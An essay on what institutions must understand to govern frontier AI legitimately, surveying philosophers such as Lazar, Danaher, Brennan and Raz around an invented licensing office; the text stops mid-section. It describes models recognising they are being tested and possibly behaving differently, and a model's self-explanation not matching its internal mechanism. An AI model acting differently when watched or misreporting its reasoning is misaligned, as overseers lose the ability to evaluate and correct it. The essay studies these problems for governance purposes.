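# What Institutions Must Understand to Govern Advanced AI Legitimately

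## Who controls advanced AI, and what it means to govern without understanding

Institutions govern advanced AI by making binding decisions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These decisions determine who may build the models, who may use them and for what, and when someone must switch them off. Companies, regulators, government testers and armed forces all claim some right to decide. None of them fully understands the models, because developers train them instead of writing them line by line. When ordinary software misbehaves, programmers can search for the faulty line, but training produces a working model without an account of how it works. Whether anyone can rightfully govern such a system, and how much they would have to understand first, is a question for political philosophy as much as for engineering.

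### How training produces a model

A model is essentially a very large collection of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the standard design. Simple processing units, which loosely resemble neurons, are arranged in layers, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units. Text or images enter the first layer, each layer transforms what it receives, and the last layer produces the output. In a model that processes images, the first layers may detect edges and deeper layers may detect faces.

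An algorithm, not a person, sets the model's weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs the model on billions or trillions of examples. A language model's task is to predict the next fragment of a text. After a wrong prediction, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process continues for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by showing it examples of good answers, or by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a checker can verify. They test it along the way and continue until they are satisfied with the scores. Finally, they build a product around the model, with filters, web access and software that lets it act on a computer.

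The developer therefore knows the data, the training procedure, the scores and every weight, but may still not know how the model produces its outputs. Similarly, a plant breeder who has selected wheat for yield over twenty generations may have no idea which genes make the ears heavier. Training favours outputs that score well, whatever method produces them. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us". Its researchers looked inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59, and found that one path in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The mismatch did no harm because the sum was right, but an official who relied on a model's own explanation of something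 dangerous could be misled in the same way, with more serious consequences.

### Who claims control

Developers hold the most direct power. They decide what to train and when to release it, set the terms of use, and can alter or withdraw any model that runs on their own computers. They also write the rules of conduct they train into their models. Abiri (2026) observes in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that these private "constitutions" and safety layers shape what people across the world can say and find out, which amounts to exercising public authority without the usual public authorisation.

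Regulators claim the power to restrict advanced AI models and to stop their use. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from the makers of the most advanced models, request access for its own evaluations, require them to reduce a risk, order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Its AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and keep the other powers in reserve. Access can extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and the Office may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. One limit on recall is that nobody can retrieve the copies once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download.

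State testing institutes inspect AI models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, agreed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The Miami Herald noted similar deals with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024. An executive order of 2 June went further, creating a scheme that Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes as voluntary in form. The scheme includes classified benchmarks administered by the National Security Agency and a government-managed window for review before release. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system.

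Military and other government customers make a different claim, that the buyer of a system should decide how to use it. In May 2026 the White House considered barring companies from interfering with government use of AI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), and Anthropic and the Pentagon quarrelled over such interference the same year. International bodies claim the least control. Governments initiated the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and its advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations, but the report can only inform governments and carries no power to inspect a laboratory or halt a release.

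### Rightful power and power that people believe rightful

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. To govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution runs. Anyone who governs must justify what they use their power for, how they use it, and why they are the ones to use it. Lazar uses "legitimacy" for the "how", meaning that power is exercised rightfully and within its proper limits. "Authority" concerns the "who" and means the right to exercise power, so an institution able to block a release may still lack the authority to do so. A good answer to one question does not settle the others. For example, a developer that makes wise choices for millions of people who never gave it the job has justified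 only what it uses its power for. Lazar also endorses the publicity requirement, which holds that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether they are governed legitimately.

Sociologists use the word "legitimacy" differently. Abiri, following Max Weber and David Beetham, defines it as a widespread belief among people subject to power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. A clearer name for this is perceived legitimacy. It matters in practice because people comply with authorities they regard as proper, even when a decision goes against them. Abiri's main example is social media platforms, which let far more people speak and organise but still faced a crisis of trust when the public began to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules. A frontier model could face the same crisis even if it were safe and useful.

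Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, warn against confusing legitimacy with public acceptance. The public saw Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that people are especially likely to give automated systems unearned trust, because they stop questioning what they use every day, computation seems objective, and owners often keep the workings private. Accuracy and fairness do not establish legitimacy either, since someone with no right to make a decision can still make it fairly.

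Stone and Mittelstadt wrote about software that helps decide who gets a job, bail or a visa. Their warning probably applies more strongly to frontier models, which even a diligent public has little means of checking. Public trust or distrust is then weak evidence of whether a regulator deserves it, though distrust will make the regulator's work harder whether or not it is fair. Stone and Mittelstadt would still keep surveys of public belief, because an institution that needs support to keep operating will sometimes reform to get it.

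### Governing people with AI, and governing the AI

Most of the philosophical work concerns people governed through opaque AI. Lazar discusses governments that use algorithms to allocate welfare or inform pretrial detention decisions, and platforms that police speech. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) extends the discussion to all the social relations that search engines, marketplaces and chatbots now mediate. In these cases the AI is an instrument. For example, when a defendant gets a risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some American courts use, philosophers ask what explanation the powerful owe the defendant and everyone else.

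An institution that decides whether a model may go on sale is governing the AI itself. Such oversight assumes that overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) calls this assumption cognitive comparability, a rough parity of understanding between those who govern and those they govern, and argues that it weakens as systems become more capable. Rost rated six arrangements, from sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories, and found that legitimacy came under strain more consistently than the capacity to correct a system. Rost acknowledges that the evidence is thin. One analyst gave all the ratings, and the sample cannot show whether the strain comes from the capability of the systems or the maturity of the institutions around them.

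The older philosophy still applies, because a regulator that rules on an AI system exercises power over people. If it refuses a release, a company loses a product and a clinic may lose a useful tool. If it approves, it exposes people to risks they never chose. All of them can ask for its reasons, and the regulator may have trouble giving them, though the trouble is somewhat different from the kind Lazar describes. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people it had deemed overpaid. A class action revealed the rule behind the notices, a crude averaging of incomes, and its fault was then plain. For a regulator of frontier models, the difficulty lies in the facts rather than the rule. It could publish its rule on the first day, such as that no model may give substantial help to attackers, and still be unable to explain why it believes a particular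 model complies.

### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when the people who need to understand how it works cannot. Lazar traces this to secrecy, complexity and inscrutability. Secrecy means that the owner withholds information, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it declined to say what data it had trained GPT-4 on or how many weights the model had. Complexity means that a product has too many parts for any one person to follow. The content of a ChatGPT answer might come from the training data, any of several stages of training, or the moderation software around the model. Inscrutability comes from the mathematics of the model itself. A large model encodes billions or even trillions of relations among many variables, with jumps and reversals where a human analyst would expect a smooth curve. Even researchers with complete access cannot follow these relations.

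A court or a legislature can end secrecy by forcing disclosure. Rost thinks this would deal with most of the legitimacy problem in COMPAS, a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess. COMPAS predicts reoffending little better than untrained volunteers do. More staff and more time help with complexity. Disclosure does much less about inscrutability, because a regulator that obtains every weight of a frontier model gets numbers that the developer can't fully interpret either.

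Governments also keep secrets. The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but kept it secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Conner noted that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The American testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its officials were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), whose headline concerned the centre's independence. An American who wanted to know whether the government controls frontier models rightfully would face these obstacles well before having to understand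 a neural network.

### What the people in charge do not know

Even if all the secrecy went away, whoever had to decide about a model would still face gaps in knowledge, including about what it can do. Emergent behaviour is behaviour that developers neither specified nor predicted from the training process or from smaller models. Lazar gives the example of models that learned only to predict missing or upcoming words but could also translate, play chess and do some mathematics. Similarly, when a baker scales the same recipe from one kilo of dough to fifty, the larger mass holds its heat and ferments differently.

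Another gap is in understanding how a model's behaviour depends on its situation, which is called context sensitivity. A model that behaves one way in one setting may not do so in another. It may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that tests could miss dangerous capabilities as a result.

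The last gap concerns why a model behaves as it does. An internal representation is a pattern of activity inside a model that encodes information and does not show directly in the output. Similarly, a cyclist asked how to turn left will usually say to steer left, although at any real speed a rider first nudges the handlebars to the right. Neither the successful turn nor the explanation reveals this mechanism.

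### An invented regulator

A hypothetical country has set up a Model Licensing Office, which by law may approve the release of a new frontier model, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. The Office has ninety days to decide each application and must publish its reasons.

A developer applies to release a model that can write software and operate a computer for days at a time. The application includes test results, a description of the training, and an offer of access for the Office's own testers. Most of the results are reassuring, but the model is much better at finding security flaws than anyone expected from its smaller predecessor's scores. It behaved well in every conduct test, but in a few of the transcripts it wrote that it was probably being tested. The developer's specialists in interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal representations,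 can explain some of its refusals but little else.

Several hospitals have written to the Office in support of the application because they want the model for their overstretched computing departments. The same hospitals run old software that a skilled attacker could break into. Nobody at the Office or the developer can explain why the model does what it does. If the Office asks for more evidence, the hospitals have to wait, and on the ninetieth day it has to give an answer and sign its reasons.

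## Settling what legitimacy requires, and of whom

The Model Licensing Office has to rule on a model that nobody understands well. Whether it can do so legitimately depends partly on who is supposed to understand the model. Political philosophers have proposed several epistemic conditions, which require someone to know, understand or be able to find out something before power counts as legitimate. Different conditions apply to different people. Ferry passengers should be able to find out whether the captain holds a licence, but only the captain needs to read charts and know where the rocks are. For the Office, the conditions could apply to the public, the people its decisions affect, or its own officials.

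### What the public must be able to find out

Lazar defends the publicity requirement, which places its condition on the public. In Lazar's view, power needs justifying even when it does good, because it threatens values that are important in democracies. Someone under another's power risks wrongful interference and no longer has equal standing. When one person has power over a whole group, the group does not govern itself. A good enough purpose can outweigh these objections but does not remove them, so Lazar wants institutions to answer them by limiting power and giving it only to people the community has authorised.

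The limits apply before, during and after a decision. An institution may use no more power than its purpose needs, and only within a defined field. It must follow clear rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let anyone who faces an adverse decision see the evidence and answer it. Afterwards, people must be able to challenge the decision and ultimately replace the officials. All these limits depend on people being able to find out whether the institution follows them. A legislature cannot punish the Office for waiving its own rules if it cannot find out that the Office did so. Lazar imagines a state that uses power for good ends but whose citizens could never find out whether it kept to the rules, and thinks it would be illegitimate almost by definition.

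Authorisation is another reason for publicity. Lazar compares it with consent, since both make permissible something that would otherwise be wrong. A public that hands over powers it knows nothing about has hardly authorised anyone, just as a patient who agrees to an operation without knowing what it involves has hardly consented. Consent also has to be visible to other people. If you lent a friend your car while you were abroad and told nobody, your neighbour would have good reason to stop the friend from driving off, so you would hand over the keys or warn the neighbour. Because people can withdraw consent, everyone also needs to be able to tell whether it still holds.

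Lazar's main illustration is a town that decides to appoint 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them directly, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. A real constable's order would give you a reason to obey and bystanders a reason not to interfere, but you cannot tell a real constable from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town tried to confer authority and failed.

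If a police officer has left the badge at home, a call to the station can confirm who the officer is. No such check is possible for the constables in Lazar's town, even if they do have authority. Philosophers still dispute whether legitimacy has to be knowable. *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* calls a moral theory transparent if people can feasibly come to know whether something has the moral property it describes, and grants that good theories of legitimacy plausibly are transparent, at least at first sight. The dispute makes little difference to an institution under challenge, because if nobody can check its authority, it cannot justify itself to anybody, even if it has that authority.

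In Lazar's view, officials owe their explanations chiefly to the political community, and not only to the person affected by the decision. Suppose the Office refuses a dangerous model, but the director decides alone where the law requires a vote of the board. The developer may have little to complain about, since the model deserved refusal, but other citizens do have a complaint because they had settled who was to decide.

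So an institution need not attach an explanation to every decision, as long as it can produce one on request. Often it is just as good to explain the decision system, including the rules it applies, the evidence it admits and who has the final say. An examination board, for example, publishes its marking scheme and keeps the scripts in case of an appeal, rather than justifying every mark to every parent. Lazar would make the level of detail depend on the stakes. Explaining the system may be enough where single decisions matter little to individuals, as with the ranking of social media posts. But the release of a frontier model matters a great deal by itself, so the Office probably owes the public an explanation of both the system and the decision.

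Lazar says that a technical account of how an inscrutable model works is not essential, so the Office could meet the publicity requirement while the model stayed opaque. But a community that relies on models even scientists cannot understand gives up some self-determination. Lazar compares it to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and does well by pure luck. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. For Lazar, legitimacy and authority come in degrees, so this loss counts against an institution but does not necessarily make it illegitimate.

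Lazar argues that good results are not enough to make a regulator legitimate, since people would have reason to get rid of even a wise dictator who got good results. Many people would rather take a medicine that works than one that doctors can explain, and they might feel the same about a regulator, but medicine is a special case. Trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. The regulation of frontier models meets these conditions poorly. No randomised trial could measure what a model will do across a whole economy, and the developer who supplies most of the Office's evidence profits from approval.

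Some secrecy is compatible with all this. If the Office published exactly how it tests for hacking ability, developers could train their models to the test. Lazar would let officials explain such matters to elected representatives in a secure setting, as armed forces should. Developers cannot avoid the requirement by pointing to their terms of use. Consent carries moral weight only if people could reasonably have refused, and nobody can consent for third parties. A hospital that signs a contract with the developer cannot consent for the patients of another hospital, which attackers might break into with the model's help.

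### Whether people must be able to follow the reasons

Lazar lets citizens judge a system as a whole. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), asks for more on behalf of the people its decisions affect. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so shape what people can do within the system. Danaher asks whether people can understand the basis on which such systems work, setting aside the common worry among critics that the systems collect data covertly.

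Danaher models the argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Estlund's argument runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and we should judge the legitimacy of a procedure by its outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know better than the rest which outcomes these are.
3. If so, a procedure is more likely to be legitimate when those people hold all or most of the power to decide.
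4. Concentrating power in a knowledgeable elite therefore makes legitimacy more likely.

Estlund presents this as a threat and rejects the conclusion. Legitimate procedures must rest on reasons that the people under them can obtain and understand, and a knowledgeable elite may be unable to supply such reasons. Its members may know more than they can put into words, or fail to make their knowledge comprehensible to anyone else. Danaher thinks that algorithms are even more likely to fail in this way, and argues:

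1. A legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in decisions and to understand how they come about.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses as an illustration. People used to stock warehouses by putting books with books and kettles with kettles. Amazon's software instead assigns each item to whatever shelf has space and plots a route for the worker who fetches it. Everybody understands that the purpose is efficiency, but no worker could find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public institutions could end up in the same position, adopting one useful system after another until nobody can follow how a decision was made.

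Danaher argues that people subject to an algorithm's decisions need to know more than its purpose. If tax inspectors let an algorithm choose whom to audit, people who know only that it picks out likely evaders have no way to challenge its choices. Respecting them as equals requires letting them examine and criticise the factors that count against them, though not every step of the calculation. Secrecy, complexity and inscrutability all make this difficult. A sceptic might say that the programmers are the real rulers, but Danaher replies that the threat would then be rule by the knowledgeable again, and that the programmers may not understand the whole system either.

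Danaher's argument needs some adjustment to fit the Office, because the algorithms it describes help make decisions, whereas the Office makes a decision about a model. The developer can dispute the Office's factors, such as the score on a hacking test and the threshold for refusal, even if neither side can explain how the model achieved the score. But an overworked regulator with ninety days to decide might be tempted to have another AI model read thousands of pages of transcripts and simply adopt its verdict, in which case Danaher's premises would apply in full.

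Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, argues against the strong form of Danaher's first premise. Under this "strong comprehensibility condition", a government's decision has no legitimacy unless people can understand it and take an informed part in it. Chomanski notes that Danaher does not seem to go that far, since Danaher weighs the loss of understanding against benefits such as better tax collection. Under Chomanski's weaker condition, a lack of understanding is a reason to think a decision less legitimate, but other reasons may outweigh it. The government then has to justify using an opaque system, which it may be able to do.

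Chomanski also requires that understanding be possible in practice, not only in principle. In one example, the charter of a city called Springfield requires a public consultation before the council changes a law. The council invites everyone but holds the meeting in a place that only a helicopter can reach. Learning enough about algorithms to question one is expensive, and the poor, whom governments often single out for algorithmic decisions, can least afford it. Most voters also have little reason to make the effort, because one vote rarely changes anything. When some local governments offered residents mapping software so that they could help plan their cities, participation did not increase. A licensing decision that only a specialist could follow would be understandable to most citizens only in principle.

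Chomanski also doubts that human officials are much more transparent than machines. Chomanski imagines a Queen Oona who tries criminal cases and gives clear, accurate reasons for her verdicts. A more realistic Oona is harsher when she is hungry or when her polo team has unexpectedly lost, and Chomanski cites studies that found similar lapses in real judges. This Oona becomes more accurate when she consults a sage who never explains anything. Independent auditors find that the sage does better alone, and Oona begins to defer to the sage whenever they disagree. Chomanski thinks we should accept this, because we would accept an Oona who had reached the same accuracy through a knack she could not put into words. Research on bail supports the doubt about human transparency. Judges said they weighed many factors, including a defendant's ties to the community, but in practice they followed the prosecutors'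 recommendations.

Oona's story works because the auditors can count correct verdicts, but in many real cases nobody can. Lazar points out that when a judge keeps a defendant in custody, there is no fact to check about what the defendant would have done if released. The same problem arises when a regulator refuses a model, because nobody can observe whether it would have caused harm. The bail research is harder to answer. Lazar holds that institutions can explain their decisions by citing procedures and evidence, without examining anyone's private motives, but the judges also cited evidence that did not drive their decisions. Outsiders would therefore need to compare a regulator's published reasons with the pattern of its decisions.

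Chomanski's weaker condition is more useful for frontier models. If people had to understand the model as well as the decision, no decision about the model could be legitimate, including a decision to leave the developer alone.

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only through its consequences, when opaque government leads to violations of the public's rights and of the obligations that rulers owe the public. Algorithms do not seem to be subject to such obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the standards for human government apply to algorithms with less force, and that opponents of rule by algorithm need a new argument.

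Officials plainly have obligations, so this does not excuse a human regulator. It does help separate the gaps in their knowledge that give someone a grievance from those that don't. Nobody has a grievance if no one can explain why a model writes better poems in French than in Spanish. If the Office refuses a licence because of a score it cannot interpret, the developer loses a fair chance to answer the case against it. If the Office approves the model on the basis of such a score, the hospitals' patients bear a risk that no one has properly assessed.

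### Whether the institution knows enough

An institution can be open about everything it does and still be incompetent. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) and *Against Democracy* (2016), the political philosopher Jason Brennan proposes a competence principle. Brennan presumes it is unjust for an incompetent body to take away people's lives, liberty or property, or to seriously harm their prospects. The same presumption applies when a generally competent body decides incompetently or in bad faith. Brennan compares such bodies to a jury. Jurors who ignore the evidence, or convict because they dislike the defendant, wrong the defendant even if the verdict is correct. Brennan argues that voters impose decisions on one another in much the same way, that many know too little to do it well, and that giving more power to the better informed might therefore be just.

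Restricting the vote is by far the most disputed part of this. The principle fits regulators more easily than electorates, because nobody has a right to be a regulator. An Office with well-qualified staff would still decide incompetently, and so fail the principle, if it never opened the transcripts in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested. Competence would also vary with the task. Officials who can tell whether a developer reports its accidents on time may be unable to tell whether its model will help attackers. An Office that found it lacked the competence to rule would have to get help, narrow its ruling, or pass the matter to someone more competent.

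There may be no one more competent. In that case the principle, read strictly, would forbid the Office either to approve the model or to refuse it, although it must act on the ninetieth day. If it stood aside, the developer would decide, with many of the same gaps in knowledge and a financial interest as well. Brennan's jury example suggests how to resolve this. Jurors did not see the crime and may never be sure who committed it, but they are competent if they attend to the evidence, weigh it sensibly and acquit when it is insufficient. A regulator could likewise be competent to rule on a model it does not fully understand, provided it knows what its evidence supports and has a defensible rule for deciding when the evidence does not settle the question.

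In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in submitting to another's will. He answers with the service conception, which holds that a legitimate authority serves the people subject to it. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) sets out its conditions. Under the normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate only if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. The independence condition also requires that getting the right answer on the matter be more important than deciding for oneself. This would allow an authority to regulate the safety of hospital software but not to choose people's religion.

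Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides and other water toys from the marina. Members want a well-run club, and the board is better placed to judge what that takes. Its rule replaces the members' own weighing of the arguments, much as a court's judgment settles a dispute. A hospital's computing manager is in a similar position with the Office. The manager already has good reason to keep attackers out but cannot measure a model's hacking ability, and so will do better to follow a competent ruling than to guess.

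Guessing correctly would not be enough to make an authority legitimate. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, considers a flight attendant who panics in an emergency and yells random instructions that happen to get everybody off the plane. Peter denies that the attendant has legitimate authority, because that requires either knowing what to do or being ready to defer to someone who does.

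Raz later added that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani calls this the knowability condition. The condition brings Raz close to Lazar, although Raz is concerned with each person who has to obey and Lazar mainly with the political community. Placani doubts that people can satisfy the condition, for three reasons. Evidence that following an authority helps gives them reason to act as if the authority were legitimate, but not to believe that it is. They may have no common scale for comparing getting the right answer with deciding for themselves. And the right answer may be too vague for anyone to tell whether the authority brings them closer to it.

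It is especially hard to tell whether the Office has helped, because people would have to judge it by its track record, and a short record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose the Office has approved ten models and no disaster has followed. Even if every approval had carried a one-in-ten risk of disaster, which would be appalling, the chance of no disaster in ten approvals would still be about 35% (0.9^10).

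Peter also explains what separates authority from good advice. Stephen Darwall, a critic of Raz, imagines a financial expert who knows how you should save for retirement. You would be foolish to ignore the expert, but you would not be answerable to the expert for doing so. Peter accepts this, and adds that expertise can ground authority only where a directive activates a reason that people already have. Drivers have a reason to all keep to the same side of the road, but no reason to prefer the left until someone in a position to settle the matter tells them to. Licensing is partly like this, because hospitals, insurers and software firms all need one answer to plan around.

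Expertise can settle only some political questions, however. On abortion, climate change or social services, both the facts and the values are hard to establish, and people can validly contest experts' claims. If legitimacy always required expertise, no decision on such matters could be legitimate. Hershovitz had already argued, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, that Raz's thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Peter's remedy is to add a second basis for legitimacy, mutual accountability, which means that people hold one another to a decision or a procedure. Two neighbours who cannot establish where the boundary between their gardens runs can appoint an arbitrator and abide by the result, without either believing that the arbitrator has found the true line. On Peter's account, legitimacy therefore depends on justified belief about the right course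 when such belief is available, and otherwise on what citizens are willing to hold one another to.

The Office would have to sort its questions accordingly. Competent testers can largely settle whether the model can break into the hospitals' old software, and a minister who overruled a clear result to please the developer would act illegitimately. But the testers have no special knowledge of how much risk of a break-in is worth accepting for a year of better computing. The legislature has to answer that question or set up a procedure for answering it. Peter leaves open how far each basis extends, and this gap matters because experts have a motive to overestimate how far their knowledge reaches, while politicians have a motive to call any unwelcome finding contested.

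### Why knowing best does not settle who decides

Developers know more about their models than regulators do, but this does not by itself entitle them to make the decisions. Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy and answers it by asking, "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* explains that Estlund takes authority to be the power to create duties through commands. Being right does not give anyone that power. A neighbour who can see that your roof is about to leak may tell you so, but may not order you to repair it.

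At least one court has drawn a similar distinction. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the risk-scoring tool COMPAS at sentencing. It required warnings about the tool's limits and held that a score could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reads this as an instance of Estlund's distinction and adds that it is sustainable only while judges can still exercise independent judgement. The same would apply to an Office that took advice from the developer's engineers. If nobody in the Office could tell good advice from bad, the engineers would in effect be deciding, even if the Office issued the licence.

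Brennan agrees that expertise does not give anyone the right to rule, and replies that the competence principle only disqualifies the incompetent. The two positions are compatible. A surgeon needs both the skill to operate and the patient's consent. Similarly, a frontier developer with excellent researchers still needs consent.

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Robert Dahl answered an older version of the experts' claim, Plato's proposal that people of superior knowledge and virtue should rule as guardians. As Rost summarises Dahl's reply, nobody could meet such demands in practice, and no identifiable group has ever shown that it does. Guardians would need technical skill, an understanding of the general good and a steady will to pursue it. The staff of a frontier laboratory may well have the technical skill, but it gives them no special insight into how much danger other people should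 accept, and many of them own shares whose value depends on the answer.

Part of Dahl's case against guardianship rests on human limitations, but Rost points out that a superintelligent system could conceivably have the knowledge that Dahl thought impossible for any human group. Opponents of guardianship would then have to rely on their other arguments, such as the appeal to equality and self-determination from which Lazar starts.

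### The assumption of rough parity

Rost argues that theories of legitimate government share an unstated assumption. John Rawls held that citizens must be able to accept the reasons for political power, so they must be able to follow those reasons. Philip Pettit wants citizens to be able to contest arbitrary interference, so they must be able to recognise it. People who judge an authority by Raz's standard have to assess its track record. Each of these abilities presupposes the rough parity that Rost calls cognitive comparability. Nobody needed to state the assumption because it has always held among human beings.

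Rost imagines a superintelligent system that holds a limited public office, such as monitoring compliance with treaties. Human institutions can override it and must periodically renew its mandate. Citizens might be unable to follow its reasoning because they lack the tools to read it, and better tools might then solve the problem. But the reasoning might also be beyond human understanding, even with full access to it. Rost expects this of a superintelligent system, since the point of giving it the office is that it can reason in ways people cannot. No tool would then make its reasons public in Rawls's sense.

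Rost also expects the usual checks to fail together. A central bank may not fully explain its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor and decline to reappoint one who performs badly. With a superintelligent official, published reports, hearings and the threat of dismissal would all fail, because each depends on someone being able to tell whether the official has done well.

Rost defines the system as beyond human understanding and then applies theories that require understanding, so one can fairly object that the result is built in. Rost replies that the same framework gives mixed verdicts on existing institutions, so a negative verdict is not automatic. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but it does not establish that any actual system will be beyond human understanding, and Rost does not predict that one will be.

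Much of the argument does not carry over to humans who govern AI. The Office's officials think like other citizens. When they write that they refused a model because it broke into a copy of a hospital's network, any competent reader can follow the reason and object to it. The parity Lazar and Danaher need, between officials and citizens, is intact. The gap in understanding is between the officials and the model, which has no authority over them and whose reasons they don't have to accept.

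Rost's thesis applies to the Office less directly, through the facts its reasons depend on. The Office may state that the model will not help attackers once the hospitals have installed it. If the officials cannot check this, the legislators who question them probably cannot either, and the checks on the Office weaken together, much as Rost describes. Legislators could still dismiss the director, but they would not know whether they should. Rost also applies the distinction between unreadable and incomprehensible reasoning to the oversight of language models. He expects checks to weaken together wherever models' capabilities grow faster than the tools for interpreting them.

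The lack of parity does less damage to corrective control, which is the ability to notice that a system is going wrong and to stop, limit or change it, even if no one understands the cause. An official can withdraw a licence without following the model's reasoning, as long as the harm is visible. Parity between officials and citizens could still erode through changes inside the Office. If its staff could no longer keep up and let AI models judge other AI models, the people signing the reasons would not understand them, and the Office would come close to the arrangement Rost imagined.

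These conditions are compatible, and together they put most of the burden on the institution. It needs a mandate from the community and competence for the particular decision. Citizens need to be able to check that it has both, which does not require them to understand the inside of a model. Officials have a harder task, because anyone who examines their reasons will eventually reach a factual claim about the model, and somebody has to be able to support that claim. The table lists each theory's condition and what follows if an institution such as the Office does not meet it.

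| Theory | Who must know | What they must know | What failure implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity requirement (Lazar) | Reasonably competent citizens, sometimes through their representatives | Whether the institution keeps to its limits and who authorised it | The institution loses legitimacy and authority, to a greater or lesser degree |
| Argument from opacity (Danaher) | The people whom decisions affect | The factors behind a decision, beyond its general purpose | A threat to legitimacy, which has to be weighed against the benefits |
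| Weaker comprehensibility condition (Chomanski) | The people whom decisions affect | Enough to take an informed part at a reasonable cost | The institution has to justify the opacity, and may succeed |
| Opacity as a cause of violations (Volkov) | Whoever needs the knowledge to use a right or fulfil an obligation | Whatever that right or obligation requires | Illegitimacy only if someone's right or an official's obligation is violated |
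| Competence principle (Brennan) | The decision-makers | How to weigh the evidence for the decision at hand | The decision is presumptively unjust, and someone more competent should make it |
| Service conception (Raz) | The institution and the people subject to it | The institution: what people already have reason to do. The people: whether following it helps them do so | People may treat its directives as advice |
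| Expertise and mutual accountability (Peter) | The institution, wherever expertise exists | The right course of action, and where expertise about it runs out | Illegitimacy if it ignores available expertise or claims expertise that it lacks |
| Expert/boss fallacy and critique of guardianship (Estlund, Dahl) | No one, since knowledge cannot confer the right to rule | Not applicable | Experts whom nobody has authorised may advise but not rule |
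| Cognitive comparability (Rost) | Those who govern and those whom they govern | Enough of each other's reasoning to judge it | Several checks fail together, and better institutional design may not restore them |

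## Taking stock of what is not understood about the systems

Some of the factual claims behind the Model Licensing Office's ruling will be much harder to support than others. Some of the relevant facts are unknown to everyone, some are known only to the developer, and some have come to light months after the event. The Office needs to tell these cases apart because it can order a developer to hand over records, but that won't supply facts that nobody has discovered yet.

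### Abilities that arrive ahead of schedule

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that only selected organisations were given access, to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and distinguished finding a vulnerability, or weakness, in a program from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the weakness to make the program do something its owner never allowed.

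Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an independent evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. On one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

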